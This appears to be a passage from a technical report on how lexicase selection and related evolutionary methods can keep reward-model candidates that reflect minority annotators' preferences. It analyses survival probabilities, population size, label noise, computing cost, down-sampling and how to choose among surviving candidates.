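Suppose candidates of some type, such as those that rank responses as the minority does, win any one selection event with probability $P$. A population of $S$ holds $S$ events per generation. All of them choose other candidates with probability $(1-P)^S$, so the type wins at least once with probability $1-(1-P)^S$. To last $G$ generations, it has to do this $G$ times in a row:

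$$P_{\text{survival}} = \left(1-(1-P)^S\right)^G$$

Shahbandegan and Dolson adapt this formula from earlier work that applied ecological theory to evolutionary algorithms. These are its values for 100 generations, the length of POPL's language-model run:

| Chance of winning one event | Survival with 100 candidates | Survival with 1,000 candidates | Population needed for 95% survival |
|---|---|---|---|
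| 10% | 0.997 | nearly 1 | 72 |
| 5% | 0.55 | nearly 1 | 148 |
| 1% | practically 0 | 0.996 | 754 |
| 0.1% | practically 0 | practically 0 | 7,572 |

Few settings fall between near-certain survival and near-certain loss. A survival probability of $1-\delta$ over $G$ generations requires a population of roughly $\ln(G/\delta)/P$. Halving $P$ doubles the required population, while running ten times as many generations increases it by only about 30%.

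$P$ can be much smaller than the minority's share of the comparisons. In the earlier example, the specialist for a minority with 10% of the comparisons won only 1.1% of events once the population contained a good compromise. This raises the required population size from 72 to about 680.

The formula assumes that $P$ stays constant, which requires the rest of the population to change little. Plain lexicase selection makes this assumption easier to meet because identical candidates pass or fail each case together, so a type reduced to one copy is as likely to be selected as before. In a tournament, its chance would shrink with the number of copies.

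The formula also assumes that offspring behave like their parents, but POPL adds noise to every copy, so they may not. If only half the copies still rank the comparisons as the parent did, the effective $P$ is halved. For a type with $P = 0.01$ in a population of 1,000, the probability of surviving 100 generations then falls from 0.996 to 0.51. A developer should therefore treat the populations in the table as minimums.

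### When every objective conflicts with every other

Shahbandegan and Dolson used the formula to find out when lexicase selection can't handle objectives that contradict each other completely. In their test problem, a candidate is a list of $D$ whole numbers $v_1, \dots, v_D$, each between 0 and some limit. Its score on objective $i$ is

$$O_i = v_i - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j$$

Raising one number improves one objective and worsens all the others. A specialist can then win only when its own objective comes first, which has probability $1/D$. If $t$ is the survival probability that counts as reliable, solving the survival formula for $P$ gives the condition

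$$1-\left(1-t^{1/G}\right)^{1/S} \le \frac{1}{D}$$

Here $G$ is the number of generations a specialist must survive before one of its descendants improves on it. With $t = 0.5$ and $G = 500$, the values used in the simulations, the condition allows at most 15 objectives for a population of 100 and 152 for a population of 1,000.

If the condition doesn't hold, running the search longer won't help. The search starts with every number at zero, and the first improvement on one objective lowers the scores on all the rest. The new specialist dies out before it can produce a better one, and the population stays where it began. In the simulations, plain lexicase selection never succeeded when the condition failed. When the condition held, success depended on running the search for long enough. The simulations treat a type as certain to survive if its chance exceeds $t$ and certain to die out otherwise,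 so the real boundary is less sharp, though the table above suggests it is still fairly sharp.

Preference data should be easier than this, because the labels within each group are mostly compatible and thousands of comparisons from two groups needn't contain thousands of conflicting objectives. Shahbandegan and Dolson themselves hypothesize that the number of groups of conflicting or unrelated objectives determines the difficulty.

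ε-lexicase selection needed larger populations than the plain version. With a constant tolerance, the region of failure grew as the tolerance increased. Setting the tolerance by the median absolute deviation worked better than fixing it at 2 or 4, but still not as well as having none.

A tolerance can make specialists less likely to be selected. Suppose the population contains one specialist per objective, with a score of 1 on that objective and −1 on all the others, and one candidate that scores 0 on everything. Without a tolerance, each specialist wins $1/D$ of the selection events. With a tolerance of 1, only the first objective's specialist and the all-zero candidate remain after that objective, and no later objective separates them. The all-zero candidate then wins half of all events, and each specialist wins only $1/(2D)$, which doubles the population needed.

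Shahbandegan and Dolson don't claim a full explanation, but they mapped the populations that the search could reach in a small version with 30 candidates and five objectives. Without a tolerance, the search could only improve. With a tolerance of 1, it got stuck in a loop, and with a tolerance of 2, it could improve but also get worse again.

### Forty specialists out of a hundred

Jose Hernandez, Alexander Lalejini and Charles Ofria designed a similar test to compare selection methods. Each candidate is a list of 100 numbers between 0 and 100, and only the largest counts. The candidate gets that number as its score on the matching objective and zero on the other 99. They ran each method 50 times with 512 candidates for 50,000 generations. The online supplement, *Chapter 4 Contradictory objectives results*, gives the average number of objectives on which the final population had a near-perfect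 specialist:

| Selection method | Objectives with a near-perfect specialist |
|---|---|
| Non-dominated sorting with fitness sharing | 86.4 |
| Lexicase selection | 38.6 |
| Fitness sharing alone | 3.8 |
| Non-dominated sorting alone | 1.3 |
| Tournament selection | 1.0 |

Fitness sharing lowers the fitness of candidates whose scores resemble those of others. The best method needed both fitness sharing and sorting into fronts, so the result isn't evidence for sorting by itself. The result also doesn't carry over directly to NSGA-II, which uses crowding distance instead of fitness sharing.

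The survival formula explains the lexicase result well. Shahbandegan and Dolson calculate that, with this population size and number of generations, a single specialist has an even chance of lasting if there are about 46 objectives, and all the specialists have an even chance of lasting together if there are about 35. The observed 38.6 lies between the two. By the same calculation, a population of about 1,570 would have an even chance of keeping all 100 specialists. Lexicase selection can hold many conflicting specialists, but non-dominated sorting with fitness sharing held more with the same population size.

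### Population size on a fixed budget

A larger population needs more evaluations (one candidate considered on one case) per generation, so a developer with a fixed number of evaluations gets fewer generations to improve the specialists. Hernandez, Saini and Moore (2024) measured this trade-off in *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis*. They gave lexicase selection 1.5 billion evaluations per run and compared populations of 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000. The smallest population could run for 300,000 generations and the largest for 3,000.

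On the test with 100 contradictory objectives, the population of 5,000 found and kept a near-perfect specialist for every objective in all 50 runs. Smaller populations kept fewer specialists. But on a different test, where a single candidate could do well on everything, populations of 50, 100 and 500 reached the target, while those of 1,000 and 5,000 ran out of budget first.

They then added duplicates of randomly chosen cases to the contradictory test. This resembles preference data in which the majority has labelled many similar pairs. Duplicates make the other cases less likely to come first and use up budget. With 100 or 200 duplicates, the population of 5,000 still did best. With 400, the population of 5,000 had only 600 generations. It kept nearly every kind of specialist but hadn't finished improving them, and populations of 500 and 1,000 ended up with more near-perfect ones, with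 1,000 doing best.

A developer should therefore start from the smallest group worth protecting, estimate how often its specialist wins by running the filter many times, and choose a population somewhat larger than the minimum this estimate suggests. Any remaining compute is probably better used to run more generations. Removing near-duplicate comparisons also helps, as long as the developer keeps opposite labels on the same pair.

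### Measured disagreement in preference data

Published figures on disagreement vary widely. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 3.58% of labels are noisy in HelpSteer (1,013 of 28,264 samples), compared with 47.77% of 355,456 samples in SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes. If nearly half the labels were random errors, the data would contain almost no information about what people want, so the SHP figure probably includes a lot of real disagreement.

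The type of question also affects how much annotators agree. *SoliReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for generated video, cites a dataset whose annotators scored videos on a multi-point scale. In one trial, their agreement was below 0.1, barely better than chance. The paper also cites a project whose annotators answered yes-or-no checklists and agreed about 89% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the second doesn't subtract the agreement expected by chance. The rates mentioned earlier also differ widely, at 68% for people repeating their own choices and 94% for annotators of one image dataset.

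None of these rates measures error alone. If two annotators disagree on 20% of comparisons, each may be making mistakes on about 11% of all comparisons, or they may be making no mistakes and want different things where they disagree.

### Wrong labels under averaging and under selection

Averaging copes well with independent errors. Suppose a share $q$ of annotators really prefer response $a$ to $b$, and each label is flipped with probability $e$. The expected share of labels for $a$ is then

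$$q' = e + (1-2e)\,q$$

With $q = 0.7$ and $e = 0.2$, this gives 0.62. The reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49 but still favours $a$, as it will whenever fewer than half the labels are flipped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites theoretical guarantees that moderate noise need not prevent a model from learning, provided the data are well structured. Noise can still harm averaging, though. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ordinary reward models tend to memorise wrong labels, which are more common on complex or ambiguous prompts.

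Case-by-case selection has no such cancellation, because one label can decide an event. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comparisons, one of them has the wrong label, and only one candidate agrees with it. That candidate wins whenever the mislabelled comparison comes first, even if it fails the other 999. La Cava and colleagues give the probability that a particular case comes first at least once in a generation. For 1,000 cases and 1,000 selection events, it is

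$$1-\left(\frac{999}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

The candidate therefore becomes a parent in about 63% of generations for as long as it exists. An honest minority that supplied a single comparison would get the same protection.

The survival formula separates the two once a minority has supplied several consistent labels. Suppose a minority supplied ten of the 1,000 comparisons, and its specialist passes all ten and wins whenever one of them comes first:

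| Population | Chance that the minority's specialist lasts 100 generations | Chance that the candidate with one wrong label lasts 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.996 | practically 0 |
| 5,000 | nearly 1 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | nearly 1 | 0.995 |

A population of 1,000 keeps candidates that fit the minority's preferences but loses those that fit only the mislabeled comparison. A population of 10,000 keeps both, so a larger population isn't always safer when labels are noisy. Collecting more comparisons without enlarging the population also helps, because each mistake becomes a smaller share of the data while the minority's share stays the same.

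But population size doesn't change how often wrong labels influence selection. If 10% of the labels are wrong, one selection event in ten starts with a wrong label. This does little harm when many candidates agree with that label, because later comparisons pick a good candidate from that group. It does more harm late in the search, when most candidates are good and so fail the mislabelled comparison. The few that pass may be poor at everything else. Lexicase selection was designed to reward success on difficult cases, and it can't distinguish those from mislabelled ones.

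There is little evidence on how much this matters for human preferences. POPL's theorem doesn't cover noisy labels. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues' language-model experiment used real human comparisons, which surely contain some errors, but none of their experiments varied the error rate.

### Choosing a tolerance

A tolerance addresses a different problem from label noise. If comparisons are scored pass or fail, a tolerance below one point changes nothing, and a tolerance of one point lets every candidate through.

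With the Bradley-Terry loss, a tolerance stops tiny differences in loss from eliminating candidates, but a flipped label can still eliminate a good one. If the label is wrong, a reward model that correctly favours one response by 3 has a loss 3 points higher than a model that favours the other response by 3, so the tolerance would have to be at least 3 to keep the good model. The losses on a single comparison don't show whether its label is a mistake or a minority preference, so the same tolerance would also keep the majority's specialist on a minority's comparison, and that comparison would no longer protect the minority.

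*Automating Parent Selection Configuration in Genetic Programming with Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the choice of ε can substantially affect performance. La Cava and colleagues tested both hand-tuned and automatic tolerances on regression problems and got the best results with the median absolute deviation. It can fall to zero, though, when many candidates have the same loss. *MGPO* (2026), which trains models to design proteins, avoids this by using whichever is larger, a fixed minimum or the median absolute deviation in the current pool:

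$$\epsilon_c = \max\left(\epsilon_{\text{lex}},\, \mathrm{MAD}_c\right)$$

This is a sensible rule for losses on individual comparisons, but the minimum should stay small. A developer who wants to keep specialists can most simply score comparisons as pass or fail and use no tolerance. A developer who uses a tolerance should check that the minority's specialist still wins some events, because the Pell Grant example and the all-zero candidate above both show how easily a compromise can replace it.

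### Repeat labels

Asking the same annotator again is the most direct way to find slips. If an annotator errs independently 10% of the time, the majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Asking three times triples the cost of labelling, and people may remember their earlier answers.

When several people label the same comparison, lexicase selection can use each label as a separate case. Reducing the labels to a majority vote would remove many mistakes, but it would also remove the minority's preferences. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models on the share of annotators who chose each response, using datasets with several labels per comparison, including MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3.

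Filters for bad data carry the same risk. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a filter that removes logically inconsistent labels and keeps genuine disagreement. But it counts annotators as disagreeing only when they prefer the same response and grade the pair differently, such as "good" and "normal" against "good" and "bad". This definition doesn't cover two students who choose opposite responses, so a developer who used the filter would have to make sure that it didn't delete one student's label.

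Language models can help with relabelling. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, language models guided by people matched the original human labels more often than people alone did. This is useful for maths or code, but for contested preferences a language model may well replace an unusual choice with a common one.

### Grouping cases by annotator

Another remedy is to combine several comparisons into one case, so that errors cancel within the group. *Lexicase Selection in Learning Classifier Systems* (Aenugu and Spector, 2019) introduced a version called batch-lexicase selection, which divides the data into batches and keeps every candidate whose accuracy on the current batch exceeds a threshold. Aenugu and Spector used it to evolve sets of if-then rules for classification, usually with batches of 100 and a threshold of 90%.

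One of their four datasets was noisy. The task is to identify the digit on a seven-segment display when each segment has a 10% chance of being wrong. Plain lexicase selection did worst on this dataset, batch-lexicase selection did reasonably well, and a method that selects by overall accuracy did best. *DALex* (2024), which proposes a faster alternative to lexicase selection, also describes batching as an improvement on noisy data.

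This is the closest available test, but the noise was in the inputs, not the labels. Aenugu and Spector also blame the poor result on the rules, most of which covered fewer than five examples, so noise may not have been the main cause.

Their batches would also be a bad choice for conflicting preferences, because random batches bring back the averaging that lexicase selection was meant to avoid. They recommend batches of 5–10% of the data, without regard to who supplied each item. If a minority supplied 10% of the comparisons and always disagreed with the majority, a random batch of 100 would contain about ten of its labels. The majority's specialist would pass about 90 and the minority's about ten, so the minority's specialist would almost never survive.

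Batching comparisons by annotator avoids this problem. Suppose every annotator labels 20 pairs and makes mistakes on 10% of them. A candidate that shares an annotator's preferences passes 18 on average, while one with the opposite preferences passes two. The opposite candidate would tie or beat the matching one only about seven times in a million. Even with five labels per person, it would beat the matching one less than 1% of the time. If each comparison is its own case, the first case in a selection event has a wrong label 10% of the time.

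A tolerance becomes useful here because the score is now a count. Without one, a candidate that has memorised all 20 labels, including the mistakes, would usually beat the candidate with the annotator's true preferences. With a tolerance of four, the candidate with the true preferences stays in the pool 96% of the time, but a compromise that passes 16 of the 20 would stay too.

Grouping also gives each annotator the same chance of coming first, however many pairs they labelled, so $P$ depends on the minority's share of annotators instead of its share of labels. The method requires annotator identifiers and has not been tested on human preferences.

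### Held-out comparisons

A developer can also set some comparisons aside and test the surviving candidates on them. A candidate that reflects a real group's preferences should predict that group's other choices, while memorising a wrong label doesn't help a candidate on new comparisons. La Cava and colleagues, and Aenugu and Spector, held out 30% of their data to test the final result. They measured overall performance, which is the wrong measure for a candidate that specialises in a minority's preferences, because such a candidate should fail most comparisons on which the groups disagree.

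The check should therefore use one annotator's held-out comparisons at a time. It needs a fair number of them, because more candidates pass by luck in a large population. A candidate that guesses at random gets at least eight of ten comparisons right 5.5% of the time, so about 55 out of 1,000 such candidates would pass if that were the requirement. If the requirement is 16 of 20, only about six would pass, while a candidate with the annotator's true preferences would still pass 96% of the time at a label error rate of 10%.

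Without identifiers, the developer can run the lexicase filter again on the held-out comparisons and count how often each candidate wins. A specialist for a real minority should still win sometimes. A candidate that won only because of one wrong label should rarely win, although another wrong label could favour it by chance. This use of the filter is also untested.

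## Computing cost and ways to reduce it

Protecting a small group can take a population of a thousand or more candidates over many generations. The compute required depends mainly on how much of the model each candidate includes. If the candidates are small last layers that share one frozen language model, the whole search takes little more compute than running that model over the data once. Searching over complete language models takes about 100,000 times as much.

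The method takes computing time to score every candidate on every comparison, to filter the population when choosing parents, and to repeat both steps for as many generations as random variation requires.

### Scoring the candidates

Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons and runs 1,000 candidates for 100 generations. Each response, together with its prompt, is 500 tokens (word pieces) long, and the reward model has seven billion parameters. A language model needs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so one pass over the data takes

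$$100{,}000 \times 2 \times 500 \times 2 \times \left(7 \times 10^9\right) = 1.4 \times 10^{18}$$

operations. An A100, a data-centre processor from Nvidia, can do at most about $3.1 \times 10^{14}$ per second. At 40% of that speed, the pass takes about three hours.

If the candidates differ only in their last layer, as in POPL, one pass is enough because they all use the same 4,096 features. A candidate with weights $w$ passes a comparison if

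$$w \cdot \left(f_{\text{chosen}} - f_{\text{rejected}}\right) > 0$$

where $f$ stands for a response's features. The developer can store the feature differences, which take up less than a gigabyte, and score the whole population with one matrix multiplication per generation. All 100 generations together need about $8 \times 10^{13}$ operations, or less than a second on the same processor.

If each candidate has different weights throughout the network, the developer can't reuse the features. The developer must then run the data through a seven-billion-parameter model 100,000 times, once for each candidate in each generation. That takes $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ operations, or about 36 years on one A100. By comparison, training a single reward model on the averaged loss takes roughly as much computation as three forward passes through the data per epoch.

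A low-rank adapter (LoRA) is a pair of small matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. Adapters save memory because all the candidates share the frozen weights, but each candidate still needs its own pass because its adapter changes the features that later layers receive.

### Filtering the population

Lexicase selection may have to look up every candidate's result on every case to choose one parent. With $N$ candidates, $N$ parents and $T$ cases, La Cava and colleagues therefore give a worst case proportional to $TN^2$. Tournament selection needs only $TN$, because it adds up each candidate's errors once. In the example, lexicase selection needs up to $10^{11}$ look-ups per generation, and tournament selection needs $10^8$. At a billion look-ups per second, the worst case would take almost three hours over 100 generations, about as long as running the language model.

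Most selection events finish much sooner because the pool shrinks quickly. According to *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023), an event in a diverse population often takes closer to $N + T$ steps than $N \times T$. In the example, this reduces the filtering time for the whole run to about ten seconds. ε-lexicase selection has the same worst case as plain lexicase selection. In *Epsilon-Lexicase Selection for Regression* (2019), four versions of ε-lexicase took between 82% and 120% as long as tournament selection, and 105% on average.

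The filter is slow when candidates are very similar. If two candidates get different results on $k$ of $T$ comparisons, the filter needs $(T+1)/(k+1)$ comparisons on average to separate them. For a minority specialist and a majority model that differ on 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons, that is about 100. For two near-copies that differ on ten, it is about 9,100, and the filter can never separate identical candidates. The developer can merge identical candidates before filtering and pick one of them at random if their group wins, which leaves each candidate's chance of being selected unchanged.

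Scoring all the candidates before filtering them also helps. Ding and Spector estimate that gradient lexicase selection with four networks takes about four times as much computation as ordinary training. But *DALex* reports that it took 29 hours on one image-classification network, compared with one hour for ordinary training. The program ran the networks on one image at a time, which makes poor use of a graphics processor. Selection slowed further once the networks got nearly every training image right, because few images then separated them.

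DALex, the method the paper proposes, scored each network on the whole training set and took 9.1 hours. Filtering a finished table with four rows takes almost no time, so most of the time saved probably came from scoring many images at once, which would work equally well with ordinary lexicase selection.

### Generations of random variation

The number of generations is the hardest part of the computation to predict. Gradient descent calculates which direction to move the weights, while random noise produces a good direction only by chance. With $d$ weights, a random step typically moves only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ as far in the best direction as a gradient step of the same length. For a last layer with 4,096 weights, that fraction is 1/64, and the best of 1,000 random steps gets about 5% as far as the gradient step. With seven billion weights, the best of 1,000 gets about 0.004% as far.

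Varying only the last layer reduces both the computation needed for each generation and the number of generations. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues name the lack of gradients as a limitation of POPL and suggest adding them in future work.

### What POPL and EvoPref cost

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues report that POPL takes less than an hour on one A100 for a reward model with seven billion parameters. This is plausible for last layers, but computing the features alone would take about three hours in the example above. Their figure probably leaves out this step or is based on less text.

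Training the reward model that supplies the features takes additional compute. Siththaranjan and colleagues had already fine-tuned that model on pooled human preferences. A developer starting from scratch must do this ordinary reward-model training first, so the averaged loss still shapes the features. If the training discards information that matters only to a minority, no choice of last layer can recover it.

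In *EvoPref*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) evolve 32 LoRA adapters for a seven-billion-parameter language model over 50 generations. Each adapter answers 256 prompts per generation with up to 512 tokens per answer, for a total of 409,600 responses. They gave EvoPref and the gradient methods it was compared with the same budget of 48 GPU-hours on A100s. EvoPref's peak memory was 24 GB, compared with 40 GB for Direct Preference Optimization, because it doesn't compute gradients. It also produced over 100 adapters instead of one model. They acknowledge that well-tuned gradient training may produce a competitive single model faster, and that models with 70 billion parameters or more would require ways to evaluate candidates with less compute.

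EvoPref uses automatic scores for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, averages each over many prompts, and applies NSGA-II to the three averages, so this budget isn't an estimate for lexicase selection on human comparisons. Under the example's assumptions, the same population and number of generations would take about 13 hours on one A100 if the adapters were reward models and lexicase selection used 256 human comparisons per generation.

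But a population of 32 is so small that, by the survival formula from the previous section, a type of candidate would need to win about 19% of selection events to have a 95% chance of lasting 50 generations. EvoPref reduces the risk of losing a type by keeping an archive outside the population. It divides the possible combinations of the three averages into 1,000 cells and keeps one good adapter in each cell it reaches, even if the population later loses that adapter. An archive adds little computation, but it protects a minority's specialist only if that specialist differs from other candidates on the scores that define the cells.

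*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes EvoPref with a different base model, two objectives and 200 generations, so the 48-hour budget shouldn't be applied to that version.

### Down-sampling

Down-sampling reduces the computation needed for scoring in proportion to the number of comparisons it leaves out. *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2023) compares two ways of choosing the subset, the simpler of which is to draw a new one at random each generation. This saves little when only last layers are scored, using stored features. With full models, using 256 of the 100,000 comparisons per generation would cut the computation from 36 years to about 33 days.

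Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues used small batches for their simulated tasks. In the grid task, they drew 640 preferences every ten steps, stored their features, and used batches of 64 for selection. In the robot tasks, they drew 512 preferences every 25 steps and used batches of 256.

Small batches can eliminate specialists in a small group's preferences. If a minority supplied 1% of the comparisons, a random batch of 64 contains none of them with probability $0.99^{64}$, or about 53%. If the whole generation uses this batch, and the majority's comparisons in it contradict the minority's preferences, the minority's specialist can't win any selection event and leaves no descendants.

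The table shows how large a shared batch needs to be for a population of 1,000, assuming that the specialist wins exactly when one of the minority's comparisons comes first:

| Comparisons per generation | Chance that a batch has none from the minority | Chance that the specialist lasts 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 53% | practically 0 |
| 256 | 7.6% | practically 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.84 |
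| 2,000 | practically 0 | 0.96 |
| 5,000 | practically 0 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 (all) | 0 | 0.996 |

A batch of 1,000 comparisons almost always includes some from the minority, but sometimes only two or three, and the specialist then wins very few selection events.

Drawing a separate batch for each selection event avoids this problem. One of the minority's comparisons then comes first in 1% of events, whatever the batch size. But 1,000 separate batches of 64 would cover about 47% of the dataset, so the developer might skip only about half of the scoring.

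Informed down-sampling is meant to choose a more varied subset of cases. As *A Static Analysis of Informed Down-Samples* (2023) describes, the algorithm first scores a random part of the population on all the cases. It counts two cases as similar if mostly the same candidates pass both, and it gives priority to cases that differ. This could help a minority when the majority has labelled many similar pairs, because the algorithm would leave out most of the near-duplicates.

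However, the algorithm can also choose mislabelled comparisons over the minority's. Suppose ten of 1,000 candidates are minority specialists, and the algorithm scores 100 candidates on every comparison, which takes a tenth of the computation needed to score all 1,000. About 35% of the time, these 100 include no specialist. If they all fail the minority's comparisons, those comparisons look the same as a mislabelled one that everybody fails, so the subset of comparisons may include the mislabelled one instead of the minority's.

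### Probabilistic lexicase selection

Probabilistic lexicase selection and DALex also speed up the filter by approximating it. In *LLM-Meta-SR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) list these two methods, but not down-sampled lexicase selection, as suitable for vectorised computation, which processes many candidates at once. Both still need a score for every candidate on every case, so they reduce only the time spent filtering.

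Once per generation, probabilistic lexicase selection calculates the approximate chances described earlier, then uses them to draw all the parents. Ding and colleagues found that this made selection up to ten times faster on program-writing problems. On four of the seven problems, more than 80% of its choices overlapped with those of lexicase selection.

The stated worst-case cost of probabilistic lexicase selection equals that of one lexicase selection event, but this seems too low. The algorithm first compares candidates in pairs to remove dominated ones. That can mean comparing about $N^2/2$ pairs on $T$ results each, which makes the cost proportional to $TN^2$. Preference data would often come close to this, because one candidate rarely dominates another across thousands of comparisons. *DALex* also reports high runtimes for probabilistic lexicase selection on large datasets.

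The approximation can make a minority's candidate too likely or too unlikely to be selected. In the earlier example with 1,000 undisputed comparisons and 100 labels split 70/30, lexicase selection chooses the minority's candidate 30% of the time, while the approximation chooses it 47% of the time. If nine candidates side with the majority and each fails a different undisputed comparison, the approximation chooses the minority's candidate only 12% of the time, while lexicase selection still chooses it about 30% of the time.

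An optional setting, $\alpha$, raises every probability to the power $\alpha$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Values below 1 make the probabilities more equal. In the earlier example with a strong compromise, the specialist for a minority with 10% of the comparisons has a probability of 1.9% at $\alpha = 1$ and 9% at $\alpha = 0.5$. Lowering $\alpha$ could replace some of the extra population that a small group needs, but it would also help a candidate that only fits one wrong label.

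### DALex and random averages

DALex replaces the filter with a weighted average that changes for every selection event:

1. Draw a random importance score $z_t$ for each case from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$.
2. Turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, using $w_t = e^{z_t} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$.
3. Choose the candidate with the lowest weighted average error.

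When $s$ is very large, the case with the largest weight outweighs all the others, the second outweighs all those after it, and so on. The weights then act like a random order of cases, and in the limit DALex makes the same choices as lexicase selection. When $s$ is 0, all the weights are equal, so the candidate with the best ordinary average always wins.

For the Pell Grant example with two specialists, A and C, and the generalist B, the chances can be calculated exactly:

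| Setting $s$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 18% | 64% | 18% |
| 3 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| 20 | 48% | 4% | 48% |
| 200 | 49.8% | 0.4% | 49.8% |

B can win even though it isn't the best on either case, but a dominated candidate can't win, because the candidate that dominates it has lower error under any positive weights.

*DALex* argues that tournament selection loses information because it averages the errors only once, before selection. Taking many averages with different weights can preserve specialists. A developer who wants to protect a minority can therefore still use averages, as long as the weights sometimes make the minority's comparisons decisive.

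The right value of $s$ depends on the size of the dataset. With 100,000 comparisons, the most important one typically has about 1.6 times the weight of the second at $s = 3$, and about 20 times at $s = 20$. The paper used 3 for regression, but at that setting a minority's comparison could easily be outweighed by the majority's comparisons combined. The paper recommends about 200 for problems that suit plain lexicase selection.

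DALex can do all the selection events with one matrix multiplication. The paper gives the number of operations as proportional to $T^2N$, but the sizes of its matrices imply $TN^2$, the same as the worst case for lexicase selection. DALex is faster because graphics processors multiply matrices very efficiently. In the example, each generation needs about $2 \times 10^{11}$ operations, which take a small fraction of a second.

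The paper also suggests training many last layers by gradient descent, each with different random weights on the comparisons, which would avoid the slow search by random noise. If the data identifies annotators, it would make sense to give all of one person's comparisons the same weight, so that each model learns a consistent set of preferences. This combination is untested on human preferences.

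### Gradient-free training of whole language models

Since 2025, several research groups have fine-tuned large language models without gradients. Most use evolution strategies, which create a population of variants but then average them into one model.

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned all the weights of models with up to eight billion parameters, using a population of only 30. Each step adds random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to the model's weights $\theta$, scores the $N$ variants, and updates the original model:

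$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n \varepsilon_n$$

Here $Z_n$ is a variant's normalised reward and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. On arithmetic puzzles, this method raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 8.1% to 61.2%, while the best reinforcement learning result was 51.3%. Random noise can evidently work much better in a large pretrained model than the earlier calculation about random directions suggests.

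But this method doesn't preserve specialists, because it keeps none of the variants after the update. It also averages over the cases. *DART-ES* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which each variant's reward is an average over a batch of prompts. A change that helps a minority and harms the majority by the same amount per person lowers this average, so the update tends to move the model away from it.

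The variants may not be worth keeping anyway. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026), more noise produced worse variants but better training, because the average of the variants gave a better direction for updating the model.

In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) made large populations much faster to run. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for each weight matrix from two thin matrices, so a processor can run many variants together. It reaches up to 91% of the speed of simply running the model, and one experiment used a population of more than a million. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) shows that using even the thinnest possible matrices loses little sampling efficiency. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, it increases the main variance term by about 0.1%. EGGROLL also averages its variants into one model.

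Lexicase selection could use some of these techniques. Qiu and colleagues save memory by storing the random seeds that generate the noise. POPL also creates candidates by adding noise, so it could store each one as a starting model and a list of seeds instead of 14 GB of weights. But EGGROLL can score each variant on very little data because errors in individual scores partly cancel in the average, whereas lexicase selection needs every candidate's results on the same set of comparisons. The full-model example would therefore remain impractical even with very efficient processing.

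Some recent methods keep separate candidates. *Neural Thickets* (2026) samples random variants of a pretrained model, keeps the best ones and combines their answers by majority vote. It reports that specialists for different tasks are common near the weights of large pretrained models. If specialists for different preferences were also common there, one that suits a minority might be easy to find, but its answers could still lose the majority vote.

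In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) matched or exceeded the results on most reasoning tasks by adding a random bias to an unchanged model's output scores. The gains may therefore come from varied answers and voting, so they are weak evidence that useful specialists are common.

*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) evolves a population of separate language models together with the tasks that test them. One version of *MGPO* uses ε-lexicase selection to choose which protein-design variants survive. Its cases are a few reward components and a measure of novelty, so the filtering takes very little computation. It removes each chosen variant from the pool before choosing the next, so one variant can't fill every place. Neither method learns from conflicting human comparisons.

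## Choosing from the surviving candidates

Selection leaves the developer with a set of reward models or policies. A low-income student benefits only if the chatbot then uses one that ranks responses as that student would. Even if a specialist survives a hundred generations of selection, the developer can still discard it when choosing which candidate to use.

Suppose a run ends with four reward models, which give these rewards to the two responses in the Pell Grant pair:

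| Candidate | Reward of the grant response | Reward of the other response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Lowest | −1 | −3 |

Low-income students are a quarter of the users and supplied a quarter of the labels. Candidate 1 ranks the pair as they do, and the other three rank it as everyone else does. If the chatbot always gives the response with the higher reward, the outcome depends on how the developer uses the set:

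| Use of the set | Low-income students get | Everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|
| Match a candidate to each user's own comparisons | Grant response | Other response |
| Average the four rewards | Other response | Other response |
| Take the lowest of the four rewards | Grant response | Grant response |
| Draw a candidate at random for each response | Grant response 25% of the time | Grant response 25% of the time |
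| Return the candidate that passes the most comparisons | Other response | Other response |
| Let the deployer pick one candidate | Depends on the pick | The same response |

### Matching a candidate to the user

Only the first option gives both groups what they want, but it requires information about the user. In a simple simulated task, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues picked one reward function for each group, using that group's preferences in an amount equal to 2% of the training set. In their grid task, they took the ten best policies for each group. POPL produces the set of candidates without group labels, but in both tests the researchers knew which group they were choosing for.

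2% of 100,000 training comparisons is 2,000, more than any student will answer. Far fewer can be enough if the questions are well chosen. Suppose users answer against their own preference 10% of the time, and the developer starts with equal confidence in the four candidates. If the student chooses the grant response, the probability that candidate 1 is right rises from 25% to 75%. If, on another pair, the student chooses the response that only candidate 1 ranks higher, it rises to 96%.

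Randomly chosen questions are much less useful. If the candidates disagree on only one pair in ten, five random pairs include none they disagree on 59% of the time, and the answers then don't help choose a candidate.

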